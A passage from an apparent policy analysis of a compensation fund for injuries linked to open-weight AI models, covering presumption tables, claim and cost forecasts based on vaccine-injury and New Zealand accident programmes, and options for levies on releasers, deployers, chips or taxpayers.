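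For claims B and D, the answer depends on what the fund compares the events with. The fraudster could have cloned the granddaughter's voice with a closed service or hired a mimic. If the pensioner had to prove that he would still have his savings without the release of this speech model, he would almost certainly lose, and so would nearly every other victim of misuse. Courts don't usually require this kind of proof from, for example, the victim of a speeding driver, who need not show that the driver would have stayed at home without that particular car.

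A fund should ask whether the model's output was a necessary part of what actually happened. If a pensioner sent money because a cloned voice made him believe he was talking to his granddaughter, the voice was necessary. Whether open release increases total fraud bears on who should finance the fund, but it can't be settled claim by claim.

### A presumption table for two harms

An AI injury table would need different presumptions for different harms. When someone takes a wrong dose, the main doubt is whether the AI's advice caused the injury. Sexual images are clearly harmful, but it may be uncertain which tool made them. The draft below covers both cases. Its seven-day limit is only an example, and doctors would have to set a limit for each drug.

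| Harm | What the claimant must show | What the fund presumes | What defeats the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after an app built on an open-weight model recommends a dose of blood thinner | A record of the advice from the clinic, pharmacy or app maker; a blood test or dose record that indicates an overdose; bleeding within seven days | The advice caused the bleeding | Proof that another cause is more likely |
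| Fabricated sexual images | Images that recognisably show the claimant; the original photographs or an examiner's opinion that the images are fake; a report to the police | Someone made the images with an open-weight model | Proof that the maker used a closed service or ordinary editing software, or that the claimant took part |

A hypothetical example shows why the first row requires a sign of overdose. Suppose 100,000 patients take a blood thinner on the app's advice, and the app recommends too much for 1,000 of them. Suppose also that within a week 2 in every 1,000 patients bleed on the right dose and 20 in every 1,000 on the wrong one. If the table covered everyone who bled after using the app, the fund would pay 218 people, although the app's errors had injured only 18. If the table also required a sign of overdose, the fund would pay 20 people, two of whom would have bled anyway. This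 requirement brings back part of the question of whether the app was defective, but the fund's staff can answer that part easily by comparing a dose or a test result with a published limit, without examining the model.

The same requirement would cause some wrongful refusals. If the records were too poor to indicate an overdose in five of those 20 cases, the five patients would lose the presumption. They should still be able to prove causation individually, under something like the Althen factors.

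The person at home would also fall outside the first row, because nobody else recorded the advice. That is a serious flaw, since a fund could help this person more than almost anyone else. The fund could accept weaker evidence when it assesses a claim individually, such as a saved conversation that matches what the person told doctors on arrival at hospital. Extending the presumption to such claims would be risky, because it would give people a reason to forge conversations.

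The second row has the opposite weakness. Suppose 1,000 people apply with fabricated images of themselves. Open-weight models produced the images of 700 of them, but only the 50 whose cases led police to seize the maker's computer can prove it. A fund that required proof would wrongly refuse the other 650. With the presumption, it would refuse none of them, but it would also pay up to 300 people whose images came from closed services or editing software. Those 300 would be outside the fund's scope, though their injuries would be just as real. Under the presumption, the restriction to open-weight models would have little practical effect, which strengthens the case for covering such images whatever tool the maker used.

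Neither row rules out deliberate fraud. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2021) reports that government lawyers found altered medical records in 27 of 2,214 shoulder claims, or about 1%. The real share may be higher, because that figure includes only the forgeries they noticed. Fraud would be easier under the second row, since a claimant can produce fake images of themselves in minutes, whereas a shoulder claimant has to alter a record that someone else made. Having to file a police report would deter some people, because they could be prosecuted for a false statement.

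### Who controls the table

The shoulder claims also show how politics can change which injuries a table lists. Before adding shoulder injuries in 2017, the department consulted its advisory commission over five meetings and set up nine working groups to review the science. In July 2020 it proposed removing those injuries from the table. It accepted that injections could injure shoulders, but blamed poor technique rather than the vaccine. It argued that Congress had meant to cover only unavoidable injuries, and that vaccinators would take more care if patients could sue them.

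The advisory commission unanimously opposed the change, partly because the threat of lawsuits might discourage people from giving vaccines. The department had sent each member the draft marked "privileged and confidential", and one member thought they were not allowed to discuss it. The public sent 763 comments, most of them hostile. The department published the final rule the day after President Trump left office, nine days after the comment period closed.

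The Biden administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in April 2021, before it took effect, in a notice also titled *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2021). It did so mainly because the procedure had been irregular and the rule might discourage vaccinators during the COVID-19 campaign. The dispute was more about who should pay when a badly placed injection injures a shoulder than about whether such an injury can happen. A government could use the 2020 argument to remove the first row from an AI table, claiming that the app maker's carelessness was to blame and not the weights. The patient would then have to sue a company that might be bankrupt.

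The health department's plan for a COVID-19 injury table has raised the opposite fear, that a government will list too many injuries. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made", according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A table could still be justified, whatever his motives, because the vaccines carry a rare risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Kennedy's critics have more reason to worry about entries based on weak evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he might add autism to the VICP's table, and says opponents could challenge such a change in court.

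An AI table would attract similar pressure, because many people would read it as an official list of dangers. When the department defended removing shoulder injuries, it complained that such claims made vaccines look less safe than they were. Companies that sell closed models would benefit when entries for open-weight models were added, and releasers would benefit when they were removed.

Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by defining in the statute the test for adding an entry and having an independent panel apply it. They could also apply deletions only to claims filed afterwards, as the 2021 rule on shoulder injuries would have done. The panel would have to move faster than the vaccine programme, which took almost five years from the commission's first discussion of shoulder injuries to the final rule. The panel could add an entry for a year on early evidence and let it lapse unless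 better evidence arrived.

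## Estimating how many claims would arrive

Even with a careful injury table, a government may have little idea how many people will apply. The best long record of claims comes from the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). Claimants filed 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026, according to HRSA. Of these, 13,310 ended in compensation and 13,360 in dismissal. Since 1989, the yearly number of petitions has ranged from 84 to 2,718, and most of the large swings had little to do with how many people vaccines injured.

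### What moved the vaccine numbers

People vaccinated before October 1988 had only a limited time to claim. Petitions rose from 148 in the 1989 fiscal year to 1,492 in 1990 and 2,718 in 1991, then fell to 189 once the deadline had passed. According to *Vaccine Injury Compensation*, a 1999 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the health department was still clearing the backlog at the end of the decade. An AI fund that accepted claims for past harm would invite a similar rush. It could avoid one by covering only harm that occurs after it opens, but then the woman in claim A would get nothing if someone had made the images a month before it opened.

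Petitions jumped again from 215 in 2001 to 958 in 2002 and 2,592 in 2003. Parents had begun to claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, or a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines, had caused their children's autism. According to GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014), nearly 90% of the petitions filed from 2002 to 2005 alleged autism. The special masters grouped more than 5,000 of these claims and heard test cases on two theories of how vaccines might cause the condition. Every test case failed, and most of the other claims then failed too, which explains why the programme dismissed 2,056 petitions in 2011 and 2,286 in 2012, compared with 321 in 2010.

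Those dismissals still cost money, because the VICP often pays losing claimants' lawyers too. From 2011 to 2014 it made 2,635 payments to lawyers in dismissed cases, worth $28 million in total, up from 230 payments in the previous four years. HRSA's figures do not separate the autism cases, but they probably account for most of the increase. A mistaken belief about open-weight models could flood an AI fund with claims in the same way. The risk would be greatest if the fund covered psychological injury, since depression is common and many people use chatbots.

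The more recent growth came instead from adults, who had rarely claimed until the programme began to cover flu vaccines in 2005. Petitions rose from 803 in 2015 to about 1,300 in 2025. Shoulder injuries account for much of this rise. HRSA counted five shoulder claims in 2010, 225 in 2015 and 711 in 2019. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 580 other claims in 2015 and about 570 in 2019, so shoulder claims explain all the growth over those four years.

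The reason shoulder claims rose is less clear. The health department attributed the rise to its own signals that it might add the injury to the table, and then to the listing itself in 2017. It pointed out that reports of shoulder pain to the national database of vaccine side effects had stayed fairly constant while claims multiplied. The department was then arguing for removing the injury from the table, so it had a reason to stress the contrast. A more charitable explanation is that the injury had always existed and that patients and their lawyers learned to recognise it. The paper that gave it its present name appeared only in 2010. Under either explanation, a fund's own decisions about what to presume can multiply its claims without any change in the number of injuries.

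Removing an injury from a fund's list can also produce a surge in claims. Vaccine cases rose 72% to 2,063 in 2021, according to U.S. Courts, and halved the following year. The department's rule against shoulder claims would have applied only to petitions filed after it took effect on 22 February 2021, so people with shoulder injuries had good reason to file before then. That probably explains much of the increase.

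The sharpest rise in claims came from a new product. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reported that the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which covers emergency vaccines and drugs, received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic. An estimate extrapolated from that first decade would have been far too low.

### Awards per million doses

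Manufacturers report how many doses they distribute, so the VICP's awards per dose can be calculated. Claimants won compensation on 11,050 of the petitions they filed from 2006 to 2024, and manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years. The rate is therefore about two awards per million doses. HRSA puts it at approximately one per million, which does not match the figures in its own table. Even two is slightly low, because some petitions from those years are still pending.

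Rates for individual vaccines also varied widely around the average. Flu vaccines led to about three awards per million doses, and rotavirus vaccines to 0.4. For the HPV vaccine, the programme decided five petitions per million doses but compensated only 1.3, partly because some claimants used the programme as a step towards a lawsuit. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how often people file and how often they turn out to have a good claim.

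Open-weight models have no unit of use comparable to a vaccine dose. A host can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or every patient of a hospital chain, and copies made afterwards aren't counted. Multiplying downloads by the per-dose vaccine rate would therefore be meaningless, so an estimate for an AI fund has to start from the number of people harmed.

Lists of AI incidents don't give that figure either. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. One entry can stand for thousands of victims or for none. Haykel describes a 2021 case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug, and the child's mother overheard. This was an AI failure, but it would not have led to a claim.

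### Slower decisions and smaller awards

The VICP's eight special masters disposed of a little over 1,300 petitions in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly 160 each. More than 3,400 were still pending at year's end, according to the Congressional Research Service. Clearing them at that pace would take about 2.6 years, which is consistent with the two to three years a decision usually takes. Petitions used to take longer. GAO found in 2014 that those filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, and that one had taken more than 14.

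A bill before Congress would add special masters. The law professor Dorit Reiss supports it in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*. The bill would also raise the $250,000 limits, extend the filing period from three years to five and transfer COVID-19 claims from the CICP. Each of those three changes would bring in more claims. The transfer alone could add almost 11,000, the number of COVID-19 claims people had filed with the CICP by March 2026. If all of them moved, the present eight special masters would need more than eight years to decide them, even if nobody else filed a claim.

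The programme's total costs have not risen with the number of claims. It paid 508 awards in 2015 and 1,037 in 2025, but its total spending fell from $225 million to $207 million.

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Mean award | Total outlays | Legal costs as a share of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 172 | $1,043,000 | $189 million | 5% |
| 2015 | 508 | $402,000 | $225 million | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | $207 million | 31% |

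Awards have probably shrunk because the claimants have changed. In the early years most were children, some of whom needed care for life, and an adult with a painful shoulder needs much less. In 2018 the Justice Department put the median settlement for a shoulder claim at about $71,000. Small claims still need medical records, experts and lawyers, so legal costs have taken a growing share. In 2025 they came to about $61,000 per award, excluding the salaries of the special masters, the government's lawyers and the medical reviewers.

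The same Justice Department comparison, which HRSA cites, found a median of $22,530 for similar shoulder injuries in ordinary lawsuits. A claimant could therefore expect about three times as much from the VICP, with a lighter burden of proof and a free lawyer. These advantages probably led more people to file.

### When almost everyone claims

New Zealand shows how many claims a scheme receives when it covers nearly every accident and a doctor does the paperwork. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) accepts more than two million claims a year, according to its *Injuries in New Zealand report released* (2026). Human Resources Director's *Injuries cost New Zealand economy $8.7 billion in 2025* reported that the 2025 claims came from 1.6 million people, in a country of about 5.3 million. Work injuries made up a small part of the total, with 201,000 claims in 2025, down from the year before,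 according to *New Zealand's workplace injury rate falls, but risks remain* (Hines, 2026).

Most of these injuries are minor. RNZ's *ACC supported 160,000 people at a cost of $2.5 billion last year* (2025) reported that in 2024, when the totals were almost the same, only 162,571 people, about one claimant in ten, needed financial support while they recovered. That support accounted for NZ$2.5 billion of the year's NZ$7 billion in claim costs.

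How long people stay on the scheme can matter more than how many join it. The number of people who had received weekly payments for more than a year was growing at 14.5% in January 2025 but only 1.8% a year later, according to Insurance Business' *ACC reports slower long-term claims growth, faster early work returns*. By then, costs for the financial year were NZ$251 million below budget. An AI fund would face the same uncertainty about duration if it compensated people for lost earnings, but not if it paid fixed sums.

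### Injured people who never file

Research on workers' compensation gives some idea of how people respond to the size of a payment. John Loeser and colleagues reviewed the American studies in 1995 and found that a 10% increase in benefits was associated with 1% to 11% more claims. Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin published a cleaner test of how benefits affect time off work. Kentucky and Michigan had raised their maximum weekly benefit by about half, which increased payments to high earners but not to low earners. Only high earners then took longer to return to work. The estimates imply that a 10% rise in benefits lengthens absences by 3% to 4%.

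Some of the extra claims may come from people who exaggerate, and some from people with genuine injuries who previously thought a claim was not worth the trouble. The studies mostly provide no way to distinguish the two groups. They also measure the effects of modest changes to existing benefits, so they are limited evidence about a new fund that would raise the available payment from zero to $138,000.

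Many people with a valid claim never make one. Harry Shannon and Graham Lowe (2002) surveyed Canadian workers and found that 40% of those with an injury eligible for compensation had not applied. Workers with occupational illnesses file even less often. Jeff Biddle and colleagues (1998) studied Michigan workers whose doctors had reported a known or suspected occupational illness and found that somewhere between 9% and 45% had filed for compensation.

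Medical injuries have the lowest claim rates. Russell Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals made a malpractice claim. Claims are also rare under New Zealand's no-fault scheme, where Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson in 2006 put the ratio of compensable medical injuries to successful claims at roughly thirty to one. Patients often don't realise that their treatment harmed them, because they were already ill. The patient in claim C could easily blame the bleeding on bad luck, and may not know that the nurse consulted an app.

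### A formula, applied to bodily injury

Two lines of arithmetic connect these quantities:

- claims = people harmed × share eligible × share who file
- cost = claims × share paid × average award + administration

The formula can underestimate the number of claims if "eligible" includes only people with valid ones. Hardly any of the children in the autism claims had an injury that the VICP would compensate, so a forecast made this way would have missed almost all of the 5,000 petitions. For a budget, "eligible" has to include people who could reasonably believe that the fund covers them. The share paid then accounts for those who turn out to be wrong.

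This estimate is for a US fund with narrow cover, meaning that it pays only for bodily injury and excludes deliberate misuse. It starts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's estimate that harm from medicines puts almost 500,000 Americans in hospital each year. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI advice contributes to such harm, so the next three rows are assumptions. The shares of people who file claims are roughly within the range found among injured and ill workers.

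| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for harm from medicines | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Official estimate |
| Share to which AI advice contributed | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | Assumption |
| Share of those that involved an open-weight model and meet the other conditions | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumption |
| Share who file | 10% | 40% | 60% | Assumption, guided by workers' compensation |
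| Claims a year | 5 | 250 | 3,000 | Calculated |
| Share paid | 74% | 74% | 74% | VICP petitions filed 2006–2024 |
| Average award | $138,000 | $138,000 | $138,000 | VICP, 2025 |
| Legal costs as a share of outlays | 31% | 31% | 31% | VICP, 2025 |
| Cost a year | $0.7 million | $37 million | $444 million | Calculated |

If awards and legal costs matched the VICP's, each successful claim would cost the fund $200,000. In the middle case, 185 claimants would succeed, for a total of $37 million, excluding decision-makers' salaries. The fund would need two decision-makers in the middle case and about 18 in the high case if they worked at the pace of the VICP's special masters.

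The high case costs 600 times as much as the low one, which reflects how little anyone knows. The low case fits the present evidence best, given the lack of well-documented injuries from open-weight models' advice, but the use of AI in medicine is growing quickly. The estimate also leaves out injuries unrelated to medicines, such as those from a fire after bad advice about wiring.

### Adding sexual images and fraud

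Wider cover would greatly increase the number of potential claims. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) found that 2.2% said they had been victims of fabricated sexual images. Applied to about 265 million American adults, that rate gives 5.8 million victims. The survey asked whether this had ever happened to people, and nearly all such images are recent, so the high case spreads the victims over five years, which gives about 1.2 million new victims a year. The true number could be far lower, because when few people in a survey have had an experience, a handful of careless answers can greatly inflate the result. The low and middle cases therefore assume 100,000 and 500,000 new victims a year.

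The share of these images that come from open-weight models is also uncertain, because closed systems produce them too. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale around New Year 2026. The estimate assumes that few victims would file claims, because they may not know the images exist or may not want an official to look at them. It also assumes administration costs of 10% on top of a fixed payment of $35,000, the original amount of the American payment to victims of child abuse images.

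For fraud, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of $19,300 per complaint. The 74% success rate is borrowed from the VICP, and the other fraud inputs in the table are assumptions. The assumed filing shares are higher than for images because people who complained to the FBI have already shown they are willing to fill in a form.

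| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images: new victims a year | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Sexual images: share eligible | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Sexual images: share who file | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Sexual images: claims | 400 | 12,500 | 192,000 |
| Sexual images: cost | $11 million | $356 million | $5.5 billion |
| Fraud: complaints a year | 860,000 | 860,000 | 860,000 |
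| Fraud: share eligible | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Fraud: share who file | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Fraud: claims | 1,075 | 8,600 | 68,800 |
| Fraud: cost | $17 million | $135 million | $1.1 billion |

With bodily injury included, the middle case is about $530 million a year, more than twice what the VICP spends. The low case is $29 million and the high case is $7 billion. These estimates exclude businesses such as the firm in claim B, because there is no comparable figure to start from.

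### Which input matters most

For bodily injury, the annual cost depends most on how often AI advice contributes to harm. Varying that input from its low to its high value, with all others at their middle values, raises the cost from $7 million to $148 million. Varying the open-weight share in the same way raises it from $15 million to $74 million, and varying the filing share raises it from $9 million to $56 million. If the average award equaled the VICP's 2015 mean of $402,000, the middle case would cost $108 million.

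A government's own choices can outweigh all of these. Adding sexual images to the narrow clause multiplies the middle estimate by more than ten. Reducing the fixed payment from $35,000 to $5,000 would cut the cost of those claims from $356 million to about $51 million even if as many people applied, and probably fewer would. The standard of proof has a similar effect. If the fund refused claims as often as the CICP does, it would cost around $1 million, but it would have failed, because only about five of the 250 injured claimants in the middle case would receive anything.

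Annual averages also understate the danger of a bad year, since many apps may share one flawed model. Suppose a single dosing error put 2,000 people in hospital before anyone noticed. If 60% of them filed claims and 74% of those claims succeeded, the fund would owe $178 million, nearly five times its budget in the middle case. An error that large would attract press coverage and lawyers, so more than 60% might well file.

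### Limiting the cost of a wrong estimate

The crudest way to protect the budget is to limit the number of claims. If the fund accepted no more than 500 injury claims a year, it would never owe much more than $74 million for a year's claims. That limit would be ample in the middle case, but in the high case 2,500 people would join the queue every year, and after two years the fund would have a ten-year backlog. Congress accidentally created a similar limit when it fixed the number of special masters at eight. The alternative is to limit the annual budget and reduce every award in proportion, which gets money to people sooner but could leave someone with a serious injury a small fraction of what they need. Both designs limit what the government owes if the forecast is too low, but victims then wait longer or receive less.

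A minimum loss is easier to defend. In New Zealand, nine claimants in ten need no income support, so a minimum would probably reduce the number of claims much more than the cost. The estimate for bodily injury already includes such a minimum, because it counts only people admitted to hospital. The same official source reports more than 1.5 million emergency visits a year for harm from medicines, so a fund that covered every visit would start with three times as many people. For financial losses, the minimum should reflect the cost of deciding a claim, because spending anything like the VICP's $61,000 in legal costs to return $2,000 to a fraud victim would make no sense.

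A two-year national pilot for bodily injury would replace some of the assumptions with measurements. It would receive about ten claims in the low case, 500 in the middle case and 6,000 in the high case, so it would quickly show which case was closest. Its staff should also record the applications they refuse, including those that involve closed models, because these would give the first real evidence on the open-weight share.

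The fund could still receive many claims after a pilot that received few. The VICP received 35 shoulder claims from 2010 to 2012, and 1,987 from 2017 to 2019. Lawyers and patients need time to learn that a fund exists, and a pilot may end before any widely used model causes harm. It would therefore be sensible to keep the limit on claims for some years after the pilot, and to let the legislature raise it as claims data accumulate.

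## Choosing who pays and how much

A government can finance a compensation fund from general taxation, from a levy on the activity that causes the harm, or from both. The United States taxes vaccines to pay for its main vaccine injury programme, the VICP. The emergency programme, the CICP, depends on money that Congress votes each year. During the pandemic, Congress passed emergency spending that the health department could, but did not have to, put into the CICP's fund. KFF found little public information on how much that fund now holds, if anything.

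A government that funds compensation from general taxation does not need a new tax base and can cover any kind of harm. But injured people are few and scattered, and their compensation has to compete with other spending in each year's budget. A levy gives the fund its own income, provided the government can make someone pay it.

### A vaccine tax with money to spare

The VICP's tax is $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so a flu vaccine carries $0.75 and a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries $2.25 (American Action Forum, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*). Congress originally set a separate rate for each type of vaccine, from $0.06 to $4.56 a dose, to reflect the claims it expected. It adopted the flat rate in 1997. The flat rate is simpler but does not reflect risk. Flu vaccines lead to more than seven times as many awards per dose as rotavirus vaccines, yet both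 carry the same tax.

The trust fund held $4.70 billion on 30 November 2025, according to Treasury figures that Rizek presented. That would cover about 15 years of spending at the 2025 rate. Most of the fund's income no longer comes from the vaccine tax, which raised $131 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while interest brought in $169 million. The Treasury's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024) reports that the tax raised $242 million the year before. The 2025 tax receipts were less than the $207 million that HRSA recorded in awards and legal costs, and administration and other costs brought the year's spending to $314 million. Interest on past surpluses covered most of the difference between tax receipts and total spending.

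A change to the injury table could exhaust even a reserve of that size. Orenstein (2026) presented a rough calculation by Jesse Goodman of Georgetown University that paying $100,000 to each of 5.4 million autistic Americans would cost the programme $540 billion, more than 100 times what the fund holds. The law makes the fund the only source of payment. If it ran short, it would pay claims in full in the order they were finally decided, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §9510*, so anyone with a late decision would have to wait for new tax revenue.

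A bill from Representative Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat, would raise the tax to $2.20 and extend it to more vaccines, including those for COVID-19 once the health department lists them (PolicyRisk, *HR9672*, 2026). The higher tax would be easy to collect because all doses come from a few manufacturers, which can add the tax to the price.

### A coal tax that fell behind

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is a close precedent for a fund that compensates people with no solvent defendant. It pays American coal miners disabled by breathing coal dust when no mining company can be held responsible or the responsible company cannot pay. Congress finances it with a tax on coal, currently $1.10 a ton from underground mines and $0.55 a ton from surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the price.

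The tax has never caught up with the fund's obligations. The fund has borrowed from the Treasury, with interest, almost every year since 1979. Congress paid off about $6.5 billion of the debt in 2008 and refinanced the rest, but by 2017 the fund still owed more than $4 billion. GAO estimated in 2018 that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050 if a scheduled tax cut took effect. It also calculated that even if the government had stopped all benefits in 2019, the fund could still have owed more than $6.4 billion in 2050 because of interest on its existing debt. Congress made the higher tax rates permanent in 2022.

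The US Black Lung Disability Trust Fund uses income from coal mined today to pay for illness caused by dust that miners breathed decades ago. American coal production has roughly halved since 2008. As the industry shrank, some employers went bankrupt and left the fund to pay their sick miners' benefits. GAO reported in 2020 that three bankruptcies had transferred an estimated $865 million of liabilities to the fund. One of the companies, Alpha Natural Resources, had put up $12 million in security for about $494 million of liabilities.

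A levy on open-weight models could have the same problem much sooner. If businesses moved to a different kind of AI within five years, income from the levy would collapse, but people injured by the old models would still need care.

### Paying for one injury over forty years

Suppose the patient in claim C bled into the brain after the wrong dose and needs care that costs $100,000 a year for 40 years, at today's prices. A pay-as-you-go fund collects $100,000 from its contributors each year. A fully funded one collects the whole cost in the year of the injury and invests it. The amount it needs is:

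- cost today = yearly cost × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here n is the number of years and r is the return on investments after inflation. For the same patient, the fund needs $2.31 million if r is 3% and $2.74 million if r is 2%.

If one such injury happened every year, a pay-as-you-go levy would have to raise $100,000 in the first year, $1 million in the tenth and $4 million from the fortieth onwards. A fully funded levy would raise $2.31 million every year from the start. Pay-as-you-go is cheaper for the first 23 years and more expensive after that, which makes it attractive to governments that don't expect to be in office when the higher costs arrive. If the industry disappeared after 20 years, the fully funded scheme would already hold the money for its 20 patients, while the pay-as-you-go scheme would have no one left to charge for their care.

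The VICP avoids much of this problem by settling future costs when it makes an award, either with a lump sum or by buying an annuity. New Zealand's ACC pays people for as long as they need support, so it has to estimate costs decades ahead. Its *Service Agreement 2025-2026* (2025) says that it invests part of each year's levies for this reason. ACC was pay-as-you-go until the late 1990s. Levy payers then had to fund the full cost of new injuries while also paying off the old ones, which took well over a decade.

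### Why New Zealand's scheme is short of money

ACC now has about NZ$53.8 billion in assets to meet future costs of about NZ$63.6 billion for people already injured, according to Insurance Business' *ACC discloses turnaround plan analysis and board decision process*. Its annual results have swung widely:

| Period | Deficit |
|---|---|
| Year to June 2024 | NZ$7.2 billion |
| Year to June 2025 | NZ$1.5 billion |
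| July 2025 to March 2026 | NZ$62 million |

The first two figures come from ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) and the last from ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026). Most of the 2024 loss came from an NZ$8.7 billion increase in the expected cost of existing claims, not from money ACC had spent. RNZ's *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit* (2024) reported that ACC blamed higher costs, more claims, slower recoveries and court decisions that widened its cover.

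The shortfall is uneven because each group of payers has its own account. The accounts for work and motor injuries hold more than they need. According to ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025* (2025), the account for earners' injuries outside work holds 83% of what it needs, and the tax-financed account for people without earnings holds only 53%. Without one Court of Appeal decision on mental injury from sexual abuse, the tax-financed account would hold 72%. An AI fund would face the same risk, since a court could read "psychological injury" more broadly than the government had budgeted for.

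Government policy limits how fast ACC can close the gap by capping most levy increases at 5% a year and increases in tax funding at 7.5%. The levy on earnings is rising by nearly the maximum, from 1.67% in 2025–26 to 1.83% in 2027–28. Even so, ACC's actuaries expected new injuries in 2025–26 to cost NZ$2.56 billion more over their lifetime than the year's levies and taxes would bring in. They forecast that every account will need the largest permitted increase for at least ten years. The caps protect current payers from sudden rises but leave later payers to cover the shortfall.

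Payers also dispute how ACC divides its costs among them. In June 2026 about 50 motorcyclists gathered outside a Christchurch court to contest a levy they consider unfair (Otago Daily Times' *'Ridiculous': Motorcyclists challenge ACC levy* (2026)). ACC charges more for motorcycles because riders suffer costlier injuries, but car drivers cause many of the crashes. App makers would object similarly to a levy on medical apps, saying that the flaw was in another developer's model weights.

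### Whom to charge when the model is free

Nobody buys an open-weight model, so a levy has to fall on something near it. The candidates compare as follows.

| Payer | Ability to pay | Easiest way to avoid the charge | Models released abroad | Burden on volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasers | Large companies only | Publish anonymously or from another country | Mostly missed | Heavy without an exemption |
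| Download platforms | Limited, as most downloads are free | Use a foreign site or share copies directly | Covered if downloaded from a domestic platform | Indirect, through fees or lost hosting |
| Cloud hosts | Good | Run the model on private machines | Covered when hosted locally | Small |
| Commercial deployers | Varies | Conceal which model a product uses | Covered | None if non-commercial use is exempt |
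| Chip sellers | Very good | Buy abroad or keep old chips | Covered when run on taxed chips | A slightly dearer computer |
| Taxpayers | Very good | Ordinary tax avoidance | Covered | None beyond ordinary taxes |

One reason to charge releasers is that they decide whether to publish. A flat charge of $100 on each of the two million or more models on Hugging Face would raise about $200 million if releasers paid for all of them, but hobbyists who had uploaded dozens of small experiments would delete them. Exempting non-commercial releasers would avoid this but leave only a handful of companies to pay, several of them Chinese. A government could collect from a foreign company that sells cloud services in its territory, but not from one that has no business there.

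A charge on downloads would most resemble the vaccine tax. At $0.75 each, the three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b would raise about $27 million a year. Revenue would soon fall, because many downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. Their owners would save one copy and reuse it, and others would switch to foreign sites.

Cloud companies that serve open-weight models know which model each customer uses, and they already bill their customers. When they only rent out machines, they may not know what runs on them. A levy on hosted models would also perversely raise the price of use that a company can monitor and cut off, while exempting private use, which nobody can monitor.

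Commercial deployers are the best group to charge for injuries like the patient's, because the app's maker chose the model, earns money from it and can pass the levy on to clinics. Regulators of medical products could check which model an app contains. If the levy applied only to open-weight models, though, some makers would switch to closed ones, so a government would do better to charge similar rates for similar products, whether their models are open or closed, and cover injuries from both. Deployers are a poor group to charge for misuse, since there is no obvious reason why the maker of a medical app should pay for harm from a fraudster's telephone call.

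Chip sales are easy to tax because so few companies make advanced chips. Many European countries already add a similar charge to phones, computers or blank discs to compensate artists for private copying that nobody can trace. In the *Padawan* case of 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not apply the charge indiscriminately to equipment that businesses clearly bought for other purposes. Chip buyers would have a similar complaint, since many AI chips run closed models and their buyers would be paying for harm from open ones. The complaint would be much weaker if the fund covered all AI.

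### Should taxpayers pay for a public good?

Published weights are close to what economists call a public good, something nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish for others. Because a releaser cannot charge most of the people who benefit, it already has less incentive to publish than the public interest would justify. A levy on publication would weaken that incentive further, which is the argument for taxpayer funding.

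Suppose a university's model saves hospitals $50 million a year, causes $5 million a year in injuries and earns the university nothing. Charging the university for the injuries would probably end the release, a net loss to society of $45 million a year. If taxpayers compensate the injured instead, the benefit continues and the public that enjoys it pays for the harm. But if the injuries came to $60 million a year, taxpayer funding would help sustain a release that did more harm than good, and the university would have no financial reason to withdraw it.

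Critics can object that public money would subsidise large firms. A company that gives away a model to sell chips or hosting captures part of the benefit, so the public would be covering one of its marketing costs. American taxpayers would also pay for injuries caused by models from Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

How far this is a subsidy depends on how much liability the fund removes. If the pensioner in claim D could never have won a suit against the speech model's releaser, compensating him saves the releaser nothing. But compensating the patient saves the app's maker a great deal if the fund replaces the patient's lawsuit and never tries to recover the money from the maker. The objection therefore applies mainly to solvent businesses that would otherwise have paid.

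Governments sometimes tax a beneficial product to pay for the injuries it causes. Congress taxes every vaccine dose, even though each vaccinated person also protects others. The tax does little damage because it is small and buyers pay it as part of the price. A free model has no price to which such a tax could be added.

These considerations favour mixed funding, like New Zealand's for treatment injuries. Taxes could pay for injuries from non-commercial models, including injuries to people at home who follow bad advice from a university's model, and a levy on commercial deployers could pay for injuries from their products. Any levy would have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that if developers could choose whether to join, those with the safest systems might stay out to avoid subsidising the rest, which would raise contributions for everyone who remained.

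### A levy for a $200 million fund

An annual budget of $200 million is close to what the VICP paid out in 2025. The levy rate is that budget divided by the sales on which the government actually collects it.

Data-centre chips are one example of a broad base. Nvidia, the largest seller, had data-centre sales of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. If half of those sales were taxable in the United States, the base would be $57.6 billion and the rate would be 0.35%, or about $104 on a $30,000 chip. Nvidia's sales have grown steeply since, so the rate today would be lower.

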